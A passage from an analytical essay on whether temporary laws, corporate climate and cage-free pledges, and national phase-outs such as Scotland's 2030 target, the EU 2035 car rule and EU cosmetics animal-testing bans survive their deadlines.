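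Congress has repeatedly renewed another temporary gun law, the 1988 ban on firearms that metal detectors can't detect. Gunmakers had no such product, so keeping the ban placed little burden on them.

From the early 1980s, Congress included a moratorium on new offshore drilling leases along much of the coast in its annual spending laws. It renewed the moratorium every year for over a quarter of a century, but let it lapse in 2008 after petrol passed $4 a gallon. The earlier renewals were weak evidence of whether the ban would survive once voters blamed it for high petrol prices.

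Sunset clauses on surveillance powers restrict the government. Gersen argues that temporary laws strengthen Congress against the executive. Congress can end a temporary power by refusing to renew it, but to limit a permanent one it must pass a bill that the president may veto. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and then made 14 of them permanent. It used the other two to bargain, letting them lapse for a day or so in 2015 before renewing them with a ban on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The ban took effect on schedule six months later. The remaining provisions lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not revive them.

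Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, lawmakers from both parties demanded that the FBI get a warrant before looking at Americans' messages, and Congress passed only a ten-day extension, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital privacy. Members of both parties opposed another temporary extension, which failed in June (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). The authority expired on June 12, which the foundation celebrated in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026).

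The surveillance did not stop when Section 702 expired. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a court approves the programme annually, and the law allows collection to continue until that approval runs out. Companies still had to hand over data, though some lawmakers worried that companies might challenge this in court. The lapse strengthened opponents' bargaining position, but it had much less effect than an immediate ban would have had.

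Some expiry dates have even less effect. Congress funds many federal programmes through annual spending bills long after their legal authorisation has run out. The Congressional Budget Office found more than $500 billion of such funding in 2024.

### Does whatever is in force continue?

The record partly supports the hypothesis. Inertia protected doctors' fees and most of the 2001 and 2017 tax cuts. It also protected the 2% Medicare cut, so it can preserve a burden that has already started. However, inertia did not keep the assault weapons ban, the drilling moratorium, the device tax or Section 702 in force, and it did not stop the 2002 fee cut, the 2013 sequester or six of the seven health taxes from taking effect.

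Organised lobbying explains some of these exceptions. Gun owners, oil companies and device makers all had more at stake per person than their opponents. But lobbying doesn't explain why defence contractors failed to stop the 2013 cuts, or what happened to a tax rise on corporate research.

The 2017 tax law let companies keep deducting their research costs immediately until the end of 2021, then required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Many firms expected Congress to cancel the change before it took effect. Both parties disliked it, and it would raise taxes on some of the country's largest companies. Under both the hypothesis and the lobbying theory, Congress should have cancelled it in time, but it took effect in 2022.

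The limit on deducting research costs took effect in 2022. Democrats would not help businesses without also expanding the child tax credit, and many Republicans objected to the expansion. In January 2024 the House passed a bill that combined the two, by 357 to 70, but in August it won only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The limit applied for three tax years before Congress restored the full deduction in July 2025. In 2013, most lawmakers had likewise wanted to stop the automatic spending cuts but could not agree on what each side should get in return. The doc fixes and PAYGO waivers required less bargaining, and Congress could add them to bills it was going to pass anyway.

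## What became of corporate climate targets at their deadlines

A company can abandon its own limit more easily than Congress can. Its managers don't need a majority in two chambers, and a voluntary target usually has no legal force, so they can stop mentioning it. The 2020 emissions targets that Jiang, Kim and Lu tracked are unusually good evidence because they include those that companies had stopped mentioning.

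### The targets that came due in 2020

Jiang and colleagues took their data from CDP's annual survey, in which companies report their emissions targets and progress. They kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's emissions in at least one of two categories: emissions from its own operations, such as fuel burned in its boilers, and emissions from generating the electricity it buys. The 1,041 companies that qualified produced about 5% of the world's emissions.

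A company met its target if it reported 100% progress or marked the target as achieved. It failed if it was still reporting on the target after the deadline and had fallen short. A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before the deadline without having achieved it. By these definitions, 633 of the 1,041 companies (60.8%) met their targets, 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared.

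The coding is lenient in some ways. The researchers counted a company as a success if it met one target and let another disappear. They also left out companies that had stopped answering the survey altogether, because they judged outside business events to be the more likely cause.

Some of the disappearances were harmless, though, because the company had replaced its target with a more ambitious one for a later year. According to Columbia News Service, 117 of the companies that abandoned targets had set limits on total emissions rather than on emissions per unit of output, so the researchers could compare those limits with actual emissions in 2020. They found that 63% would have missed. If the same share applies to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, or 28%, compared with 12% of those that reported an outcome.

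The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020. Companies whose targets disappeared were more likely than successful ones to have been behind schedule in earlier years. Many seem to have dropped their targets before the deadline, when they saw they would miss them.

### What it cost to miss a target

Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes to any of three events: CDP's release of the 2020 results to investors in October 2021, the publication of a company's sustainability report, and any news coverage. They also compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after October 2021. Missing a target had no significant effect on the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage, or environmental scores from two rating providers. The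 main exception was that one of the providers, MSCI, gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

One reason is that hardly anyone knew about the missed targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that fell short. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged the shortfall in their reports, and only 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Twelve companies in the whole sample issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

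Journalists covered only three of the failures, those at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. Each company had admitted the failure in its own reports. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did about 6% and 4% worse than expected over the following two weeks, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage was responsible, but if it was, a company that admits failure risks a penalty it could have avoided by keeping quiet.

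Disclosure laws don't obviously keep targets from disappearing. Targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries that require environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. Another possibility is that companies elsewhere are freer to exaggerate their success.

Announcing the 2020 targets, by contrast, brought companies more favorable media coverage and higher environmental scores from both rating providers. The turnover theory depends on early rewards like these.

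*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 2,417 announcements made between 2006 and 2023. Share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, and fell further when the target was more ambitious or the company had paid an outside firm to check its emissions data. The companies whose shares fell most also went on to make larger cuts in emissions relative to their size. Investors therefore seem able to tell which targets are serious, and to expect those targets to be expensive.

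Among the companies whose shares fell, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals made significant cuts in emissions intensity. This is only a correlation, since companies that already intend to cut emissions may be more willing to tie pay to doing so. But a bonus does give executives a personal reason to keep the target in mind.

### How hard the targets were to meet

Many of the 633 successful targets may never have bound. The average target required a cut of only 24%, often over many years. In the UK, emissions per unit of grid electricity roughly halved between 2013 and 2020, so an office-based company there could have met a target of that size for its purchased electricity without changing anything.

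Companies could also buy certificates that let them count their electricity as renewable. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, argue that these purchases are unlikely to increase renewable power generation. They estimate that if companies keep relying on the certificates, 42% of the promised cuts in emissions from purchased electricity will not be real.

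The pandemic may have allowed some companies to meet targets they would otherwise have missed. Suppose a company emitted 100 units in its base year and promised to reach 76 by 2020. By 2019 its emissions are down to only 82, and it is on course to miss the target. Then the pandemic cuts its output and emissions by 10%, which brings emissions to about 74. The company has met its target, even if emissions return to 82 the following year. The pandemic can also make targets per unit of output harder to meet. For example, a half-empty plane burns nearly as much fuel as a full one, so emissions per passenger rise.

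There is some evidence that the successes were real, since companies that met their targets made larger cuts through measures such as energy efficiency and renewable energy than companies that missed them. However, companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions by about as much as those that met theirs, so meeting a target is a weak sign of unusual effort. Companies were also more likely to meet their targets where doing so was probably cheaper. In low-emission industries 70% met them, compared with 56% in high-emission industries. In the energy sector only two companies reported missing their targets, but about 39% had targets that disappeared.

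### Eggs and plastics

Companies have done better at meeting their egg pledges than their climate targets, at least by the campaigners' count. Hundreds of companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition founded by the Humane League to win such promises, checks each year whether companies have kept them. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89% the year before.

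The alliance wants both to show that its campaigns work and to shame companies that break their word, so any bias could go either way. A count of pledges also gives a small restaurant chain as much weight as a supermarket group. Laws also forced some of the changes. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the EU banned the most basic cages from 2012 and that ten US states have restricted caged production or sales. Companies in those places would have had to change many of their suppliers anyway.

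Pledges due in 2025 have a more mixed record. Most of the US food manufacturers in The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) kept theirs. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that Hershey and Campbell's now buy only cage-free eggs, but that Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods missed the deadline and removed their policies. The supermarket chain Kroger also missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

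The record is worse in Asia. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most companies that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release from campaigners, names ten multinationals with worldwide pledges for 2025, none of which had confirmed meeting its pledge in Asia by November 2026. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, for 2023, and it has said it will end its global commitment. Companies may have set earlier deadlines for the places where cage-free eggs were easiest to buy, in which case the 92% overstates how well they will do elsewhere.

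On plastics, many large companies missed their targets but still did better than the rest of the market. In 2018 the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity, launched the Global Commitment with the UN Environment Programme. Companies responsible for a fifth of the world's plastic packaging signed up to targets for 2025. The foundation's *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion* gives the final results. Brands and retailers that signed cut their use of new plastic by 13% between 2018 and 2025, while the market as a whole increased its use by 16%.

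Recycling Today compares some of the largest companies' 2024 data with their targets. Unilever had cut its use of new plastic by 23%, against a target of 50%. Nestlé and L'Oréal had each cut theirs by 21%, against a target of 33%, and Coca-Cola's use had risen by 10%. Five other large companies met their targets a year early, though Mondelez needed a cut of only 5%.

Companies that already planned to use less plastic were probably more willing to sign, so some of the gap between signatories and the market would likely have existed without the pledge. Signatories' total cut also grew surprisingly fast at the end, from only 6% by 2024 to 13% a year later. That jump could reflect a last push before the deadline or a change in which companies the figure covers.

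The Ellen MacArthur Foundation complains that companies outside its scheme escaped attention while those that reported openly "faced the closest scrutiny" (quoted in Packaging Dive, 2025). FedEx and Kraft Heinz could make the same complaint about their emissions targets. For the next phase, to 2030, the foundation has made cutting new plastic the main goal for brands and retailers but lets them set their own numerical targets (Rachal, 2026, *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction*).

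### Retreats before the deadline

Some companies have already weakened targets for 2030 and later. In August 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and brought BP record profits, it reduced the planned cut to 25%. In February 2025 it abandoned the cut and said it would produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2030, about the same as in 2024.

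A change of chief executive explains only part of this. Bernard Looney, the chief executive who set the target, made the first change to it himself. His successor, Murray Auchincloss, made the second while the activist investor Elliott was pressing BP to improve its returns.

In March 2024, Shell weakened its 2030 target for cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells, from 20% below the 2016 level to 15–20%. It dropped its 2035 target of a 45% cut but kept its most distant goal, net zero emissions by 2050, unchanged. It also added a goal of cutting emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15–20% by 2030.

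The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group founded in 2021, asked banks to bring their lending into line with net zero emissions by 2050. The six largest US banks left within about five weeks around the start of 2025, as Republican politicians argued that such alliances might break antitrust law. In April the remaining members loosened the requirement to aim to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and in October the members voted to shut the alliance down.

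Many of the banks kept their own climate targets after the alliance ended, but they no longer had a common standard. Each departure had made it easier for the next bank to leave. A single company that drops its own target does not affect its competitors' obligations in this way.

These cases may not be typical, since PwC counted more than twice as many companies raising their climate ambition as scaling it back.

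### When a target turns out to be infeasible

Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a company's 2020 target was and whether the company failed to meet it, so excessive ambition probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Still, companies that revise a target often say they could not have met it, and sometimes they are right. FedEx, for example, cited the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel, a shortage it could hardly fix alone.

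BP could have met its target, because an oil company can always produce less oil. A better defence of its retreat is that other producers would have supplied the oil instead, so the cut would have cost BP's shareholders money and done little for the climate. That may be a good reason to think the target was a mistake, but BP could have worked it out in 2020. The surge in energy prices in 2022 was new information, though oil prices had fallen far from their peak by the time BP gave up the target altogether.

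The hotel groups IHG and Marriott faced the same obstacle in Greater China. LiveNews.co.nz reports that none of IHG's hotels there complied with its cage-free commitment in 2025, whereas cage-free eggs made up 59% of egg spending at the hotels Marriott manages there. The two measures differ, since a hotel could buy mostly cage-free eggs and still not comply, but Marriott evidently found suppliers.

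The terms of a revision also matter. Sodexo, the French catering company, extended its deadline for cage-free eggs to as late as 2035, but only for countries where supply is still developing, which leaves a date that outsiders can check. Kraft Heinz kept its commitment in North America and Europe, but elsewhere it promises only to "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs", which it could do without ever buying any.

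Some companies have tightened their targets after making progress. SC Johnson, which makes household cleaning products, had cut its use of new plastic by a third by 2024. According to Packaging Dive, it aims to cut that use by 55% from the same baseline by 2030.

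## National climate targets and phase-outs that were weakened

Governments usually have to drop climate targets in public, so national targets are easier to track than corporate ones. The research consortium Net Zero Tracker counted 137 countries with net-zero targets in its *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, up from 124 in 2020. Its *Intent to integrity* (2025) reports that these targets cover 77% of world GDP. The figure was 93% a year earlier, and Sustainability Online's *Global net zero commitments continue to rise despite US pullback* attributes the fall to the United States. Losing that one country reduced the number of countries with targets by less than 1% but the GDP covered by about 17%.

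Most of these targets are for 2050 or later, so few of them have started to bind. The Kyoto Protocol is a better test because its first deadline has passed. In 1997, 38 industrialised countries accepted limits on their average emissions over 2008–2012. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied. The other two were the United States, which never ratified the treaty, and Canada, which withdrew in December 2011 when it was far over its limit.

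Thirty-six of the 38 countries complied, but many of the limits were easy to keep. Heavy industry in the former communist countries had collapsed before the treaty existed, and the 2008 financial crisis cut emissions elsewhere. Nine countries exceeded their limits and complied by buying emission credits from abroad, which at least cost them money.

In each case below, a government weakened a limit or proposed to. The cases can show when this happens and what comes before it, but not how often it happens.

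### Scotland's 2030 emissions target

In 2019 the Scottish Parliament passed a law to cut emissions from their 1990 level by 56% by 2020, 75% by 2030 and 100% (net zero) by 2045, according to SPICe Spotlight's *A changing climate?* (2024). The Climate Change Committee, which advises the Scottish and UK governments, had recommended 70% for 2030. Emissions took 32 years to fall to about half their 1990 level, which they reached by 2022, and Scotland would have had to halve them again in eight years to meet the 2030 target.

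In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee advised that Scotland's 2030 emissions target was no longer credible. A month later, the minister responsible told parliament that it was "out of reach" (Gilmour, 2024, *In Context*). That November the Scottish Parliament passed the *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Act 2024*. The Act replaced the annual and interim targets with five-year carbon budgets and removed a March 2025 deadline for a new climate plan, but kept the 2045 target. In 2025 Scotland set its first carbon budget, which requires emissions to average 57% below the 1990 level over 2026–2030.

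Scotland repealed its 2030 climate target, and the main pressure to do so came, unusually, from independent experts rather than an industry. The Scottish Government's *Policy Memorandum* relies on their advice that the target was "beyond what can be achieved". Keeping an impossible target in law would also have made the other targets less credible. A five-year emissions budget is less sensitive than an annual target to one cold winter.

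Scotland's 2030 climate target had become impossible partly because successive ministers had not done enough to meet it. Scotland had missed eight of its previous twelve annual targets, and its advisers had repeatedly warned that 2030 would be extremely challenging. In the preparation game, firms make a deadline harder for the government to enforce by not preparing for it, whereas in Scotland the government itself had not prepared.

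The politicians who dropped the target suffered for it. The Scottish Greens, who shared power with the Scottish National Party, were furious, and the power-sharing deal collapsed a week later. The first minister, Humza Yousaf, announced his resignation within days. Companies whose emissions targets disappeared faced no comparable consequences.

### The end of petrol-car sales in Britain

In 2017 the UK government said it would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2040. In 2020 it brought the date forward to 2035 and then to 2030, though some hybrids could stay on sale until 2035. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, postponed the 2030 ban to 2035, a little over six years before it would have taken effect.

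Sunak's Conservative Party had narrowly won a by-election in outer London that July by campaigning against a charge on older, more polluting cars, and some of its MPs wanted to weaken other green policies. Sunak said that families struggling with the cost of living should not have to pay the higher upfront price of an electric car, and that the delay would give the country more time to build chargers and let a second-hand market develop. The Climate Change Committee replied that the delay would probably raise costs for households, because electric cars are cheaper to run.

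Toyota welcomed the change, but Ford, which was investing heavily in electric cars, complained that it undermined the consistency businesses needed. Policy feedback would predict this split among carmakers, except that it began years before the restriction took effect.

The delay also had less effect than it appeared to, because Sunak kept a separate rule that required 22% of each carmaker's new cars to be zero-emission in 2024, rising to 80% in 2030. The delay could therefore affect at most a fifth of new cars in 2030, and fewer each year after that.

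Labour won the 2024 election and confirmed in April 2025 that it would restore the 2030 date. But it weakened the rule by letting carmakers sell all types of hybrid until 2035 and giving them easier ways to meet the annual quotas. Unlike most of the revisions in these cases, which went in one direction, the UK date was delayed and then brought forward again.

### The EU's 2035 rule for new cars

In 2023 the EU agreed that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. In December 2025, nine years before the deadline, the European Commission proposed a 90% cut from 2021 levels instead. Carmakers would offset the other 10% with capped credits for things like sustainable fuels and low-carbon European steel, according to *Steering Toward 2035* (2025), a summary of the plan by the law firm Akin Gump.

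Germany, Italy and the car industry had pressed for the change. Germany argued that its carmakers needed more time because of Chinese competition and US tariffs, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026). The European Commission's *Taking action for a clean and competitive automotive sector* (2025) presents the revision as help for manufacturers in meeting their 2035 targets, but the revision also lowers those targets. A better argument for it is that the last buyers to switch to electric cars, such as people who tow heavy loads or live far from a charger, are likely to be the most expensive to convert.

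The proposal has become weaker during negotiations. Euronews' *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules* (2026) reported that seven governments urged the Commission in June 2026 to keep the existing rules. But in October France and Germany agreed to drop the requirement to offset the last 10%, with France giving its support in return for German backing of stricter "made in Europe" conditions on public subsidies. The steel industry objected because it would lose a market it stood to gain under the Commission's version. The carmakers' association complained that the deal did not go far enough.

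In November the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48–30 for a 2035 car CO2 reduction target of 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The full parliament expects to vote in December. On December 5 Ireland, which chairs the talks between governments, circulated a draft with a 90% target, hoping ambassadors would approve it on December 9, according to Agerpres' *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice* (2026). Governments and parliament would then have to agree on a final text, and until they do, the law still requires a 100% cut.

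A 90% target could allow combustion engines in many more than 10% of new cars. If a conventional car emits as much as the average new car did in 2021, a carmaker could sell one for every nine electric cars. But plug-in hybrids have low official emissions, because regulators assume that people drive them largely on electricity. If a plug-in hybrid officially emits 30% of the 2021 average, a third of a carmaker's sales could be plug-in hybrids. France and Germany want to keep the assumption about electric driving unchanged until at least 2030.

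The parliamentary committee would also count a small electric car made in the EU as 1.4 cars. If that multiplier applied in 2035 and all of a carmaker's electric cars qualified for it, an 87.5% target would let conventional cars make up about 17% of its sales instead of 12.5%. If some version of these plans passes, the 2035 target will be diluted.

### The EU deforestation law

In 2023 the EU also adopted a law against selling beef, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy or wood from land deforested after 2020. Importers must be able to trace these goods to the plot of land they came from. The law was due to apply to larger companies from December 30, 2024.

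In October 2024, less than three months before that date, the Commission proposed a one-year delay. In September 2025, about three months before the new date, it called for another. Both times the EU published the final amendment only a week before the law would have applied.

Brazil, Indonesia and the United States had objected to the law, as had European forestry groups and many centre-right politicians. The official reason for the first delay was that companies and exporting countries needed more time to prepare. The Commission had itself published important guidance late. It said the second delay was needed because its computer system could not handle the number of declarations companies would have to file.

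This is a reasonable defence of a short delay, since it would be unfair to punish importers for a crash of the authorities' website. But the delays also penalised companies that had prepared on time. Nestlé and Ferrero were among the companies that opposed the second delay.

The basic ban remains, but the EU has cut the paperwork for companies further down the supply chain, exempted printed products such as books, and given the smallest businesses until mid-2027 to comply. A certification firm writing in 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026* says compliance costs have fallen by 75%. In the preparation game, if the cost of preparing fell from 4 to 1, a firm would prepare if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 10%, rather than above 40%. A rule that is cheaper to comply with may therefore survive even if two postponements have made firms doubt that it will be enforced on time.

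In July 2026 the Commission adopted further measures on which products the EU's deforestation law covers, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). By September exporters seemed convinced that the law would start on time, judging by the title of Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026). In late October Euronews still expected it to go ahead, in *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). The law has so far been delayed twice and diluted, and it will first bind on December 30, 2026.

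### Belgium's nuclear exit

In January 2003 Belgium passed a law that banned new nuclear power stations and required its seven reactors to close after 40 years of operation, between 2015 and 2025. The Green parties, which had demanded the law, lost their place in government after an election that May, twelve years before the first reactor was due to close.

Governments began to weaken the phase-out about three years before the first closures were due. In 2012 ministers decided to keep one of the three oldest reactors open for another ten years because they worried about electricity supply. Parliament extended the lives of the other two in June 2015, after one of them had already had to stop generating.

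In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Belgian government, whose energy minister was a Green, agreed to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035 instead of 2025. In May 2025, a new government without the Greens persuaded parliament to repeal the nuclear phase-out law, which also lifted the ban on new reactors. The vote was 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions.

The war did disrupt European gas supplies, and nuclear power also emits very little carbon. The argument against the extensions is that Belgium had had almost 20 years to build replacements. Repeated doubts about whether the reactors would close probably discouraged investors from building those replacements.

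Five of the seven reactors had closed by the end of 2025, so the law had a large effect despite its repeal. Two closed on schedule, in 2022 and 2023, and three closed ten years late. Reversing the phase-out was also expensive, because Engie, the French company that owns the reactors, had prepared for closure and did not want to run them for longer. To keep the last two open, the Belgian state had to take a half share in them and assume responsibility for the company's nuclear waste, in exchange for €15 billion from Engie.

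### New Zealand's generational tobacco ban

In December 2022 New Zealand passed a law under which nobody born in 2009 or later could ever legally buy tobacco. The ban was due to start in January 2027. The law would also have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600 in July 2024, and removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes starting in April 2025.

Parliament repealed all three measures in February 2024, almost three years before the generational ban was due to take effect and four months before the limit on shops was. The National Party, which had voted against the law, had won the October 2023 election and formed a coalition with two smaller parties that also wanted to repeal it. Christopher Luxon, the new prime minister, said the law would create a black market and make the few remaining shops a target for crime. The finance minister said tobacco tax revenue would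 help pay for tax cuts.

Supporters of repeal could also argue that smoking was already falling quickly without the ban and that adults should be free to make their own choices, but neither argument was new. The case fits the turnover theory closely because a new government with different aims removed the law before it had burdened anyone much.

The generational ban had few defenders, because the oldest people it covered were 15, too young to vote, and no business yet depended on it. Another measure in the same law would have ended tobacco sales at many shops within months. The generational ban might have lasted longer if the two measures had been in separate laws.

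### American car standards that arrived late

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by the 1976 model year. Congress chose the numbers to protect health, without waiting for proof that carmakers could meet them. A company that failed could be fined $10,000 per car, a penalty too large to be credible for an industry selling about ten million cars a year.

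In April 1973, about a year and a half before the 1975 models went on sale, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a clause in the law to grant a one-year extension. It did so after carmakers argued that the technology was not ready and a court told the agency to reconsider its initial refusal. Congress delayed the standards again in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo made fuel economy more urgent. The EPA granted another year in 1975 because it feared that the new catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, would emit sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress postponed the standards again, just as carmakers were about to start building 1978 models that would have been illegal to sell.

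The hydrocarbon standard took effect with 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide standard with 1981 models, six years late, though some cars got a further waiver from the latter. Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide standard, and cars did not have to meet a limit close to the original until the mid-1990s.

Although the original deadlines were extended, cars had started to change on time. When the EPA granted the first extension, it set interim standards strict enough to make most carmakers install catalytic converters, and about 85% of new American cars had them in the 1975 model year. Oil companies began selling unleaded petrol because lead ruins the converters. The extra years also had a legitimate use, since engineers could improve a device they had rushed into production.

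California's electric-car mandate took much longer to achieve its aim. In 1990 the state's air regulator required 2% of large carmakers' new cars to be zero-emission in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In March 1996, less than two years before the first deadline, it cancelled the requirements before 2003. Carmakers and oil companies had lobbied against the mandate, and independent experts had concluded that good enough batteries would not be ready in time. The regulator later let carmakers meet much of the 2003 requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

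Electric cars did not reach 10% of California's new-car sales until the 2020s. The mandate still mattered because a later version let Tesla earn money in its early years by selling credits to other carmakers. A few more years were far more useful for catalytic converters, which were close to ready in 1973, than for affordable long-range batteries, which were decades away in 1996.

### How near the deadline the changes came

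| Restriction | Lead time at adoption | First move to weaken it | Time left | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland's 2030 target | 10 years | April 2024 | Under 6 years | Years of missed annual targets |
| UK petrol-car date | 9 years | September 2023 | 6 years | A by-election and a new prime minister from the same party |
| EU car rule | 12 years | December 2025 | 9 years | Foreign competition and slow preparation |
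| EU deforestation law | 19 months | October 2024 | 3 months | Unready companies and officials |
| Belgium's first reactor closures | 12 years | July 2012 | 3 years | Worries about electricity supply |
| New Zealand's generational ban | 4 years | February 2024 | 3 years | A change of government |
| US car standards | 4 years | April 1973 | 1.5 years | An unready industry |
| California's electric-car mandate | 8 years | March 1996 | Under 2 years | Batteries that were not good enough |

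Only the deforestation law was weakened in the last few months before it was due to apply, which seems to contradict the idea that risk is concentrated just before a deadline. Pressure to weaken a rule may instead peak when companies have to commit money, which can be years before the rule applies. Carmakers need several years to develop a model and then sell it for several more, so a rule for 2035 affects what they build in the late 2020s. An importer can do much of its paperwork in the final year.

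The table also exaggerates how early governments act. The deadlines for Scotland's original target and both car rules have not passed, so the table could only include early changes to them. If these rules had survived until 2026, governments could still have weakened them later.

A change of government was the main cause only in New Zealand. In Scotland the party that had passed the target dropped it, and in Belgium a Green minister agreed to extend two reactors. Richard Nixon, who signed the 1970 American law, was still president when his EPA first delayed it. But turnover may affect how much a government weakens a limit. New Zealand and Belgium repealed their laws after a change of government, while most governments that weakened their own limits changed the date or the terms. This is roughly what the turnover and present-bias theories predict, though eight cases chosen because they were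 weakened provide little evidence for choosing between them.

Cost shocks usually hit plans that were already in trouble. Belgium had extended three reactors before the war in Ukraine, and the EPA had granted its first extension six months before the oil embargo. A shock can justify a delay, but it doesn't explain why the country was so poorly prepared.

The most useful delays left some nearer-term obligation in place. British carmakers still had annual quotas after Sunak postponed the final date, and American carmakers had interim standards to meet in 1975. The EU imposed no interim tracing requirement when it delayed the deforestation law, so a company that had not begun preparing by December 2024 could put it off for at least another year.

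## Phase-outs that took effect, and how they differ from those that did not

The EU has passed two bans on animal-tested cosmetics, which allow an unusually close comparison because they had the same aim and covered the same industry. The first never took effect, but the second did so fully in March 2013, even though scientists had not finished developing the tests meant to replace animals.

### Two bans on animal-tested cosmetics

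In 1993 the EU banned the sale of cosmetics containing ingredients that companies tested on animals after January 1, 1998. It set the date without relying on any forecast of when alternatives to animal testing would be ready. The EU's centre for validating them was about a year old and had approved none. Under the law, if alternatives were progressing too slowly, the European Commission had to propose a postponement of at least two years, which a committee of national officials could approve without a vote in the European Parliament.

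The Commission used this exit in April 1997, when *Commission Directive 97/18/EC* (1997) postponed the ban to June 30, 2000, because there was still no validated alternative. By 2000 there were three validated alternatives, two for skin corrosion and one for reactions to light. Eleven days before the new deadline, *Commission Directive 2000/41/EC* (2000) postponed the ban again, to June 30, 2002, "for the last time".

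By then the Commission wanted to abandon the sales ban. It doubted that world trade rules let the EU block an import because of how its maker had tested it, since the test makes no physical difference to the product. Its proposal, set out in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)189* (2000), would have banned animal tests inside the EU but let companies sell products tested elsewhere. Parliament wanted to keep the sales ban and give it a final date that applied whether or not alternatives existed. The Commission rejected that idea, according to a European Parliament summary.

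Parliament got most of what it wanted. Governments approved a compromise in February 2003, with France voting against (European Parliament, *Cosmetic products*, 2003). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/15/EC* (2003) set a six-year limit for ending animal tests on ingredients in the EU and most sales of products that relied on such tests. Sales could continue for up to ten years if the products relied on tests for harm from repeated doses, tests for harm to reproduction, or tests of how the body absorbs and breaks down a substance. The directive also repealed the old ban retroactively from July 2002, the month that ban had formally come into force.

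The new ban differed from the old one in who could delay it and on what grounds. The Commission could adjust the timetable only within the six- and ten-year limits, so any later date needed a new law that both Parliament and national governments approved. A lack of alternatives no longer justified a delay. A country could request an exemption only for an ingredient already in wide use that could not be replaced, and only with evidence of a specific health problem.

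France asked the Court of Justice of the European Communities to strike down the new bans but keep the repeal of the old one, which would have left no ban at all. The court held in *France v Parliament and Council* (2005) that the new bans and the repeal were inseparable, and dismissed the case.

The 2013 deadline faced its hardest test in 2011, when the Commission reported that the remaining alternatives to animal testing would not be ready in time and most would take at least another ten years. The directive required the Commission to propose new legislation if this happened. The cosmetics industry, regulators in seven countries and the Commission's own scientific advisers favoured a delay. Industry groups predicted that large companies would lose 3–20% of their turnover in the first two years, though the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation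 (EC) 1223/2009* (2013) found no independent data to verify this. Animal welfare groups and regulators in Austria and Sweden wanted to keep the date.

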